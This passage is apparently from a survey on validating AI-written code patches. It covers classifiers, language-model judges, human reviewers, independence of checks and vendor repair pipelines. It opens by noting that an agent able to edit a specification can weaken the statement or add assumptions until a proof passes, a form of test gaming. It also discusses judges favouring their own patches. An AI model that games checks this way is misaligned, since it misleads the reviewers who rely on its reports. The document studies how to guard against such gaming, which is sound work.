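An agent that can edit the specification can also respond to a difficult proof by weakening the statement until it can prove it. This amounts to editing a test, so the agent likewise shouldn't be able to change the specification without a separate review. The review must include the definitions and assumptions that the proof relies on, because an extra assumption can make a false statement provable.

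*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Claude Opus to verify the mathematics in one of its research papers. Succinct never caught the model adding assumptions or using tricks to get a proof accepted. But a mistake in the trusted base, the part that the checker takes as given, made one theorem weaker than the claim in the paper. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work, and it recommends building one as early as possible.

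## Judging patches with classifiers, language models and human reviewers

The tests, attacks and proofs described so far all need a source of expected results. If a project has none beyond the tests the agent already used, a team can evaluate the patch itself with a language model, a human reviewer or a classifier trained on earlier patches.

### How patch classifiers work

A patch-correctness classifier takes a plausible patch and predicts whether it is correct. PATCH-SIM does this using execution traces, because a correct patch should change the paths of failing tests more than those of passing ones.

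Other classifiers learn from patches that people have labelled correct or wrong, then sort new patches into those two groups. ODS, for example, describes each patch by features that its developers chose, such as the operators and variables the patch changes. Newer classifiers learn their own features from the code, which they can treat as a sequence of words and symbols, a tree of its grammatical parts, or a graph that also records how data moves.

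Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, show how both methods can fail. Two repair tools made the same edit in different parts of a Java charting library:

```
- if (dataset != null)        - if (masd != null)
+ if (dataset == null)        + if (masd == null)
```

The edit on the left is correct. The faulty method returned an empty legend whenever the chart had data, and now it returns one only when the chart has no data. The edit on the right is wrong. That method should look up an average if a table entry exists, but now it does the lookup only when the entry is missing, which crashes the program.

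ODS rejected both patches because the edits look alike. PATCH-SIM rejected the correct one because reversing the condition also changed the execution path of tests that already passed.

Song and Oh's classifier, PRISM, uses static analysis to work out how a patch changes the program's behaviour. It checks 66 features, including whether the patch removes a crash and whether a method now always returns the same value. A learning algorithm combines these features into a logical formula that rejects as many wrong patches as possible while keeping at least 90% of the correct ones in the training data.

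### Classifiers on realistic mixes of patches

Learned classifiers score well on commonly used benchmarks. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* reports accuracies of 80% to 84% for the best classifier of each type on 2,274 patches pooled from more than 30 repair tools. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) reached 88% on a set of the same size. They rewrote code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, and trained a model to treat the original and rewritten versions as equivalent.

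The precision and recall published for ComPass suggest that about half of its test patches were correct, but repair tools usually produce far more wrong patches than correct ones. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026), Williams, Avraam and colleagues therefore tested six classifiers on the mixes of correct and wrong patches that tools actually produced. Ten older tools, each with an eight-hour limit, produced 129 correct and 690 wrong patches. RepairLLaMA, which is based on a language model, produced 63 correct and 107 wrong.

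One classifier crashed on about half of the larger set, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Of the other five, these two separated correct patches from wrong ones best on the larger set:

| Classifier | Patches from | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | Multiplier t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, which prompts a language model | Older tools | 45% | 87% | 3.5 |
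| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 77% | 1.6 |
| Invalidator, which runs the program | Older tools | 92% | 35% | 1.4 |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 12% | 1.0 |

The multiplier is calculated from the two columns before it. It is about 1 for Invalidator on RepairLLaMA's patches, so Invalidator's approval adds almost no evidence that a patch is correct.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining classifiers that run the program with learned ones, because those that run the program keep more correct patches and the learned ones reject more wrong patches. But the gain could be small, because the learned classifiers recognised almost no correct patches that the others missed, and the others rejected few wrong patches that the learned ones accepted. Requiring approval from both kinds would therefore give much the same result as using the learned classifiers alone.

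### A baseline that picks patches at random

Williams and colleagues also compared the classifiers with picking patches at random. For each bug, they calculated how many randomly chosen patches a developer would have to read to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one, and compared that with how many the developer would have to read after using each classifier. On the 45 bugs where the older tools had produced at least one correct patch, random picking matched or beat each classifier 71% to 96% of the time.

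Those percentages understate how well the classifiers did, because every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, so no classifier could beat a random pick on them. For the other 29, the best classifier by this measure required less reading than random picking for 13 bugs, the same amount for 7 and more for 9.

The scoring is also based on the worst case, in which the developer reads every wrong patch the classifier keeps before reaching a correct one. A classifier that keeps four correct patches and six wrong ones therefore scores seven, although a developer picking from those ten at random would have a 95% chance of finding a correct one within five picks.

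The comparison also omits the 47 bugs for which the older tools produced only wrong patches. A developer picking at random would have to read all of those patches, while a good classifier could reject them. But when a tool produces only a few patches per bug, a classifier can save little reading. For RepairLLaMA, random picking required reading an average of 2.9 patches per bug, and the classifiers required between 2.9 and 3.1.

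### Counting the correct patches that a filter discards

Some repair tools produce a ranked list of patches for each bug. Rejecting a wrong patch at the top of the list can move a correct one into first place, but rejecting the only correct patch loses the repair. Song and Oh measured both effects on patches from ten tools. The accuracy column is calculated from their counts, and the last row is added for comparison:

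| Filter | Correct patches kept, of 589 | Wrong patches rejected, of 1,348 | Accuracy | Correct patch ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 589 | 0 | 30% | 176 |
| PATCH-SIM | 392 | 223 | 32% | 127 |
| ODS | 160 | 1,071 | 64% | 58 |
| Hand-written rules | 555 | 641 | 62% | 174 |
| PRISM | 582 | 329 | 47% | 185 |
| Reject every patch | 0 | 1,348 | 70% | 0 |

(A bug counts once for each tool that repaired it.)

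Accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that rejects every patch scores highest. The share of correct patches among those a filter keeps can also mislead. It is about 36% for PRISM and 37% for ODS, but PRISM keeps 582 correct patches and ODS keeps only 160.

PATCH-SIM rejected a third of the correct patches but only a sixth of the wrong ones, so a patch that passed was less likely to be correct than one picked before filtering. Wu and colleagues describe another study in which PATCH-SIM also did worse than in its original evaluation, rejecting 3 of 10 correct patches and 210 of 493 wrong ones. They warn that a classifier tuned on small edits needs new testing before anyone uses it on an agent's changes to several files.

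PRISM's results may somewhat overstate how well it works. Its developers ran the comparison and chose the 90% setting because it rejected the largest number of wrong patches without reducing the number of repairs. They derived the hand-written rules from PRISM's formula, so the good results of those rules don't independently confirm the method.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a patch without special training on labelled patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge patches from 35 agents on 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, then compared their verdicts with the benchmark's tests. These are the median rates across the agents:

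| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Some of the failing patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench's tests reject some valid fixes. But on the same tasks, the judges' acceptance rate for failing patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. As with tests, an old estimate of a judge's error rate may not hold for a new repair agent.

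A language model can also err at a different task, choosing the best of several patches. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among patches from three other models, and its choices passed SWE-bench Verified's tests 78.2% of the time. The best single model passed 76.8% of the time and a perfect chooser would have passed 84.4%, so Gemini achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

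Models can also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) proposes checking a rejection by running both the original program and the judge's suggested correction. If both pass the tests and give the same results on extra inputs, the system overrules the rejection.

A team can demand evidence when a model flags a passing patch as wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used models from two families to look for wrong patches without showing them the tests or the reference fix, and the researchers confirmed the reported errors with counterexamples. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of these cases without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other judged 12 wrong, so whether a counterexample shows that a patch is wrong can depend on how someone reads the issue.

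### Google's two filters

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe a system at Google that aims to spare developers from reviewing hopeless patches. One filter runs before the repair and the other after it:

1. **Abstain.** A model reads the bug report, but not the code, and estimates whether the repair agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't try.
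2. **Validate.** The system discards patches that fail the build or tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent edited, and writes a description of what a correct fix should do. A second call to the model compares the patch with that description and produces a confidence score.

The researchers tested the system on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The repair agent made 20 attempts at each, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a test that the agent hadn't seen. The last column estimates how many correct patches developers would receive if the system showed them one patch per remaining bug:

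| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Correct patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstain | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstain, then keep approved patches | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstain, then keep the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstain, then keep the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% | 6 |

With the strictest filter setting, developers would review 12 patches instead of up to 174, but they would receive about 6 correct ones instead of 20. That may be worthwhile if reviewing time is scarce. Nearly half of the patches they saw would still be wrong, so the filters can't replace human review.

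The judge approved 28% of wrong patches when it had a description of a correct fix, and 64% when it had no description and read the agent's full transcript instead. The description seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did or whether the transcript misled the model. The description also isn't fully independent of the agent. If the agent edits the wrong file, the model reads that file before writing the description.

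The validation filter, at its strictest setting, also raised the share of patches that human reviewers accepted for 198 null pointer errors in Java, from 38% to 62%. It helped less with 50 bugs that sanitizers had found, where every patch had already passed a reproduction test. Acceptance rose from 50% to 62%, but a developer who read four passing patches without the filter would find a correct one 74% of the time. For data races, in which parts of a program interfere with each other's data, the filter did slightly worse than the reproduction test alone. The researchers suggest that the model approved patches that removed the race by adding a lock, even when the lock had drawbacks that would lead a Google developer to reject the patch.

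### Do models favour their own patches?

The evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate them from 0 to 10. Models tended to rate a patch higher in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. A team can therefore avoid at least some of the bias by having the model review the patch in a new conversation.

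*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no such bias in tasks that involved following written instructions rather than repairing code. Models from four families had to accept or reject a correction that a program had verified. A model that had written the draft was no more reluctant to accept the correction than a model that hadn't seen the draft being written.

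Using a different model to judge a patch may not help much if it prefers the same kind of code as the model that wrote the patch. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to a programming problem. When only one solution included a description of the function, Claude chose it 84% of the time if one of the solutions was its own, and 76% of the time if other models had written both. After the researchers removed such differences in style, they found no significant preference for a model's own code.

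*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models judging code had only a negligible bias towards their own, but generally overestimated the correctness of code written by any model. A second model may therefore approve many of the same wrong patches, as Iyengar found with judges of maths answers.

A different method of judging may help more than a different model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites evidence that judges that run code and judges that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together. It also cites a test in which a model judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy on security patches designed to deceive.

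### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing SWE-bench results with human reviewers' decisions. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing who had written each patch. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

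Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- The patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch rejected for the last reason may still be correct, so this doesn't mean half of the passing patches were wrong. Many of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems, while maintainers more often found functional faults in those from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

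METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents submitted each patch once and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the study covered only 3 of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects.

The reviewing conditions were also unusual. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they might have recognised the human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The adjustment is also uncertain, because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. METR's published error ranges don't include this uncertainty.

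### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers can disagree even when they have a known fix for comparison. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight older repair tools. Each patch went to five developers, who could say whether it was equivalent to the fix the project had adopted or answer "I don't know".

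All five reviewers gave the same answer for 118 patches (62%). Ignoring "don't know" answers, they agreed on 155, and a majority agreed on 187. A majority verdict is therefore more dependable than a single reviewer's. Some of the disagreement came from simple mistakes. The researchers asked developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them why, and five of the eight who replied changed their answer.

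The researchers who built the repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the majority verdict on 89%. But they called ten patches correct that the majority considered wrong, and did the reverse for only two. These counts support having someone else make the final decision, but they don't prove that the researchers favoured their own work, because the researchers had also labelled competing tools' patches.

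### Cost, independence and typical errors

| Judge | Cost per patch | Independence from the patch's author | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | About one second to five minutes of computing | Doesn't rely on the agent's explanation, but depends on its training data or assumptions about good patches | Rejects unusual correct patches and becomes less reliable on patches from new tools |
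| Language model | One or more model calls, plus any test runs | Greater in a new conversation, though different models can share preferences | Accepts convincing wrong patches, especially from strong agents, and rejects some correct ones |
| Human reviewer | About two minutes with a known fix to compare, and probably much longer without one | High if the reviewer didn't build the repair tool and can check the agent's claims | Overlooks details and disagrees with other reviewers about unclear requirements or code quality |

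The two-minute figure comes from Le and colleagues' study, in which each developer judged 27 patches in up to an hour. Reviewing a new fix takes more work because the reviewer must first decide what the program should do.

Human review costs more than a classifier or language model, so a team may want to use one of them to filter the patches a reviewer sees. The reviewer will then catch some of the wrong patches the filter accepted, but won't see the correct ones it rejected. To estimate how many correct patches the filter rejects, the team can add a random sample of rejected patches to the review queue without marking them as rejected.

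## What independent validation requires

A reviewer can be independent of a repair agent in one respect but not another. For example, a reviewer who has never seen the agent's tests may still be working from the same ambiguous bug report. Wu and colleagues therefore reject a single "independent validation" label. They coded 33 studies on five separate dimensions and didn't combine these into a score, because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another.

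### Five ways a check can depend on the repair

The first dimension is who wrote a test and who saw it. Suppose an agent writes ten patches without feedback, and a script runs a hidden test on all ten and submits one that passes. The agent never saw the test or its results, but the script used those results to choose the patch, so reporting the pass as a final check would count the same evidence twice. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, a test stays independent only if both its content and its results remain hidden until the choice of patch is final.

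Validation also depends on which behaviour a test covers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at coding agents' fixes for slow code and found that in most of the merged fixes, the added tests also pass on the unfixed code. Such a test can show that the program still gives the right answer, but not that it got faster. Someone skimming the proposal could miss this because they would see a new test that passes.

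The third is where the expected results come from. SWEPatchTest, which scores generated tests on 82,579 patches, labels each patch by running the original benchmark's tests. A generated test that agrees with every label therefore reproduces the benchmark's mistakes, and a more accurate test would score lower. Rerunning a test generator with a different random seed has a similar weakness, since it changes the tests but not the source of their expected results.

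The fourth requirement is that the check ran properly. Two patches for a Java bug called Lang-43 ran out of memory during assessment, so DiffTGen, a tool that compares a patch's results with those of the developers' version, had no values to compare. If a report records that outcome as "no difference found", the patches appear to match the developers' version.

The last dimension is how people settled disputed cases. The FLAWED study's two graders were not fully independent, because both relied on the official fixes, one of which was faulty. Forcing reviewers to decide unclear cases can distort the results just as much. PatchDiff's reviewers left 51 of 77 patches undecided. If they had ruled on those 51, their reported error rate could have been anywhere from 29% to 95%.

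### What repair products check

GitHub's repair agent for security warnings relies most heavily on the original detector. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that edits the code, reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert closes, tries again if necessary, and opens a draft pull request, usually within two to four minutes. The same analyser raises the problem, guides the edit and provides the only check on the result until a developer looks at it.

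GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the agent reruns only CodeQL's standard set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from a custom query or the extended security set. Microsoft tells developers to review and test each generated fix. According to its documentation, the next scan after the merge closes the alert automatically if the fix removes the underlying vulnerability, but the scan can establish only that the rule no longer matches.

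Google's CodeMender has far more tools. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists fuzzing, differential testing, solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and a language model judge that compares the old code with the new. In one example, the agent revises its patch after the judge finds a failure. This is a sensible way to write a patch, but the judge's later approval is no longer held-out evidence, because the agent has already used its feedback to revise the patch.

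Google also sends CodeMender's patches to open-source projects whose crashes OSS-Fuzz has found. Kilian and Ingram (2026) state in *From Finding to Fixing* that each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. In PVBench, 42% of the patches from other repair systems that passed much the same checks then failed the developers' new tests. Google's engineers also review every CodeMender patch, but only during the beta. For the version sold to companies, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe a working exploit that proves the flaw is real, a model judge that checks for broken functions, and a developer who approves the patch.

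Codex Security has the longest list of checks. According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the agent reruns the original exploit, tests legitimate behaviour, tries nearby bypasses, and runs both new regression tests and the project's relevant existing ones. Even if the checks pass, a person reviews the results and what remains unproven, then closes the finding with a reason or keeps it open. The main weakness is that Codex writes both the patch and the new tests, so one misunderstanding of the flaw could affect both. In its automated mode, a single run can find the flaws, fix them and verify the fixes.

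In Anthropic's Claude Security plugin, a second agent reviews each patch and runs the project's tests when it can. According to Anthropic, the user gets the patch only if the reviewer concludes that it fixes the finding, adds no vulnerability and leaves other behaviour unchanged. If not, the user gets a note explaining why. The reviewer isn't biased by having written the patch, but both agents start from the same finding. In an account of its work on Firefox, Anthropic says a plausible patch must at least stop the bug from triggering and pass the tests, but it doesn't promise that such a patch is ready to merge.

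All four companies leave the final decision to a person, so that person's review may be the only check whose result the agent hasn't already used.

### How merged changes fared

These product pages cover procedure in much more detail than results. Popa and Flynn count 72 security fixes contributed to open-source projects in six months, but don't say how many patches the projects rejected or later reverted. OpenAI announced improvements to Codex Security's findings, such as a drop of more than 50% in false alarms, but none to its fixes.

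In *Who Finishes the Job?*, outside researchers Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that corrected merged agent changes of any kind, not only repairs. Within 30 days, 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent changes had received such a fix. The odds of receiving one were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same repositories over the same period (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change opened 70% of the fixes. The agent changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer models may do better.

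Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories up to May 2026. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for the agent-written lines. Each extra 10 percentage points of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

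Independent validation still matters for products that rely on a person's approval. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review.

Neither follow-up fixes nor reverts show the share of wrong patches. A follow-up fix requires someone to notice the fault, and half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week, so faults that take longer to appear may be missing. Reverts also include sound changes that developers undo during a redesign, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out.

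### Accepting a fix for a style warning

How many checks a patch needs depends on what could go wrong and on who knows the right answer. Evidence supports most of the individual steps in the procedures proposed here for a style warning, a memory crash and an authorisation flaw, but no study has tested any of these procedures from start to finish.

Take the SonarQube warning about the public field `_number` in the Gerrit client. The order could be:

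1. **Decide whether to fix it.** The team lists in advance the rules that an agent may fix without asking. A person decides on every suppression, because the other checks can't reject a wrong one.
2. **Build and rescan.** The rule supplies the expected result, so reusing the detector is fine here.
3. **Run the original tests, then compare the old and new programs on the same inputs.** This catches accidental changes in behaviour. The old program supplies the expected results for every input, even where its answers are wrong, because a style fix should change nothing. For `_number`, the inputs must include a recorded reply from the server.
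4. **Check what the edit touched.** A person decides if it changed a public name, a data format, a test or the analyser's settings, or if any output differed. Otherwise the team can merge it unread.

Adding an AI reviewer may not improve automated fixes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models worked on pull requests, guided by GitHub Copilot's review comments. On pull requests without defects, each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. On defective ones, the comments didn't significantly change the repair rate.

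### Accepting a fix for a memory crash

Before the repair starts, the team fuzzes the faulty program around the proof-of-concept (PoC) input to collect other inputs that cause the same crash. It gives some of these to the agent and withholds the rest for validation. The team should divide them by their path through the code rather than at random, because an input nearly identical to the PoC adds little.

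| Check, in order | What it adds | Source of the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean build and PoC replay | Shows that the reported crash has stopped | Sanitizer |
| 2. The project's original tests | Catches damage to behaviour the developers test | Developers' recorded results |
| 3. Withheld crashing inputs | Catches guards that are too narrow | Sanitizer |
| 4. Old and new programs on inputs that never crashed | Catches guards that are too broad, and damaged output | Unpatched program |
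| 5. A test of what the crashing call should do | Catches a patch that replaces the crash with a wrong result | Documentation or a maintainer |
| 6. Fresh fuzzing of the patched program | Finds remaining or new crashes | Sanitizer |
| 7. Review of the cause | Catches a fault left in place elsewhere | A reviewer who traces the bad value to its origin |

The agent can run the first two checks any number of times, but the others run only after the patch is final. At every stage, a failed build or a timeout counts as inconclusive, not as evidence that the patch stopped the crash.

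Someone should write the fifth check before seeing the patch, because afterward it's tempting to adjust the expected result to fit what the patch does. For PHP's range(), this check would have required ten numbers instead of an error. If the documentation doesn't cover the case, or an output in the fourth check differs without explanation, a person has to decide whether the result is correct. A person also has to decide on the cause in the seventh check.

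If a withheld input still crashes the program, the agent may see it, but the team then needs to test the next patch on a new batch of withheld inputs. The team should therefore prepare several batches. If the batches run out, a developer should take over the repair, because there would be no unused inputs to test another patch from the agent.

### Accepting a fix for an authorisation flaw

An authorisation flaw lets someone do something they don't have permission to do. The program runs normally while this happens, so a sanitizer reports nothing.

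An invoicing site might let any logged-in user open any invoice by changing the number in the web address. The bug report shows a customer reading another company's invoice. An agent changes the page so that only the person who created an invoice can open it. This stops the attack but also locks out that person's colleagues in accounting.

Whether they should have access may not be written anywhere. Google Cloud warns that source code rarely contains the full business intent, and that company documents are often out of date or contradictory. OpenAI advises that Codex should ask before guessing the intended security rule. The first step therefore belongs to the person responsible for the product, who could set out the policy like this:

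| User | View | Download | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Accounting colleague | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Support staff | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| User from another company | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The reported attack tests one of these twelve cells. If downloading and deleting had the same flaw and the agent changed only the viewing page, the patched site would handle seven of the twelve incorrectly and still pass a replay of the attack.

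With the policy settled, the rest could run as follows:

1. **Replay the attack, and have the creator open the same invoice in the same run.** The policy supplies both expected results. Without the second request, a site that refuses everybody, or never starts, would seem to be fixed.
2. **Try all twelve cells, keeping several hidden from the agent.** This catches both missing and excessive restrictions. The old program can't supply the expected results, since its permissions are what's in doubt.
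3. **Look for other routes to the invoices, such as exports, search results and older interfaces.** A separate agent can do the attacking. The product owner decides on any route the policy doesn't mention.
4. **Run the project's tests.** They catch damage elsewhere, though a test that expects the old, excessive access may itself need changing. A person has to approve that change.
5. **Have a security reviewer read the patch.** The reviewer compares it with the policy and also questions the policy, so this shouldn't be the person who wrote it.

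A person must make decisions at the beginning and at the end, no matter how well the automated checks go. The agent can draft the policy from the code and list its questions, but the product owner has to answer them.

### What a report on a repair system should disclose

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for any claim that a system repairs bugs. It includes the versions of the program and the model, everything the agent saw (test code, an error message or only a verdict), how many patches it wrote, and the rule for stopping. It also includes which tests ran, were skipped or timed out, who judged the disputed cases, and how much the validation cost.

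An invented example shows why the denominators matter. A tool gets 100 crashes and up to five attempts at each, and stops at the first patch that passes the visible checks. It finds one for 80 crashes. Withheld checks then accept 60 of these patches, and reviewers examine all 80:

| Withheld checks | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Rejected | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |

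The developer could truthfully announce that 80% of crashes had a patch that passed, that 45% had a correct patch the checks accepted, or that 75% of accepted patches were correct. Leaving out the undecided cases would raise that last figure to 83%. The false discovery rate is between 15% and 25%, depending on how many of the six undecided patches are correct. The headline figures don't show that the withheld checks rejected three of the 48 patches known to be correct, or how many patches the tool wrote. Either 180 or 500 would fit the description.

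A report should also separate tests on old bugs, where the judge can consult the developers' fix, from tests under working conditions, where no such fix is available. Wu and colleagues suggest running both on the same tasks, which would show how much of a judge's accuracy depends on seeing the fix.

Nobody has tested Wu and colleagues' protocol in use. They say its effect on maintenance decisions still needs measuring, and they haven't checked whether two people would fill in the five dimensions the same way. How long the protocol takes is also unknown. They propose an experiment that would keep the agent and its patches the same, add one kind of check at a time, and count the new faults found, the correct patches rejected and the hours spent.

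### Accepting a partial fix quickly

Every extra check keeps a flaw open for longer. Finding vulnerabilities used to limit progress on software security, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the project's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. These figures show the size of the backlog, but they don't give a failure rate, because some of the disclosures were recent.

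The computing needed for validation is cheap compared with the human work. In the FLAWED study, an attempt with automated validation cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, and P2Patch's repeated attacks added less than $2 per vulnerability. 1Password notes that its figures leave out the work of confirming that a patch is complete and preserves behaviour. That work falls to people who are already short of time. Kilian and Ingram report that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

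Filters save only a small part of that time. PRISM, the classifier that kept nearly all correct patches, cut the number of patches a developer would read before reaching a correct one from 609 to 537 across ten tools. A stricter filter could save more, but each correct patch it rejects leaves a flaw that needs another round of repair.

For a serious vulnerability, it can therefore make sense to accept a partial fix while the full checks continue. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw, a complete fix will take ten days, and a partial fix ready today would cut the daily chance to 0.3%. Over the ten days, the chance of a successful attack is 9.6% without the partial fix and 3.0% with it. If the partial fix has a one-in-five chance of breaking something for users, it's still worth installing as long as the breakage would do less than about a third as much harm as an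 attack.

That calculation assumes the complete fix arrives. If the team treats the guard as the final fix and the flaw stays open for a year, the chance of an attack rises to 67%, far higher than if the team had waited ten days with no guard. Publishing the guard can also show attackers where to look, which would raise the 0.3%. The case is strongest for a change that only switches off a feature or refuses a request, because its effects are easy to predict and reverse. A style warning never justifies the shortcut, since leaving it unfixed puts nothing at risk.

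Accepting a partial fix commits the team to several things:

- **Keep the finding open.** If the next scan closes the alert automatically, the team needs a record of its own, with a named owner and a date.
- **Write down what the guard doesn't cover.** This includes the checks it hasn't been through and the attacks nobody has tried.
- **Watch for damage from the first day.** Users may hit a broken feature before any test does.
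- **Finish the repair.** The final patch goes through the full sequence with inputs that played no part in building the guard. A reviewer then decides whether the guard should stay, since it may hide other signs of the original fault.

The 2016 check in plexus-utils was in effect a partial fix, though nobody had marked it as one, and its gap lasted nine and a half years.
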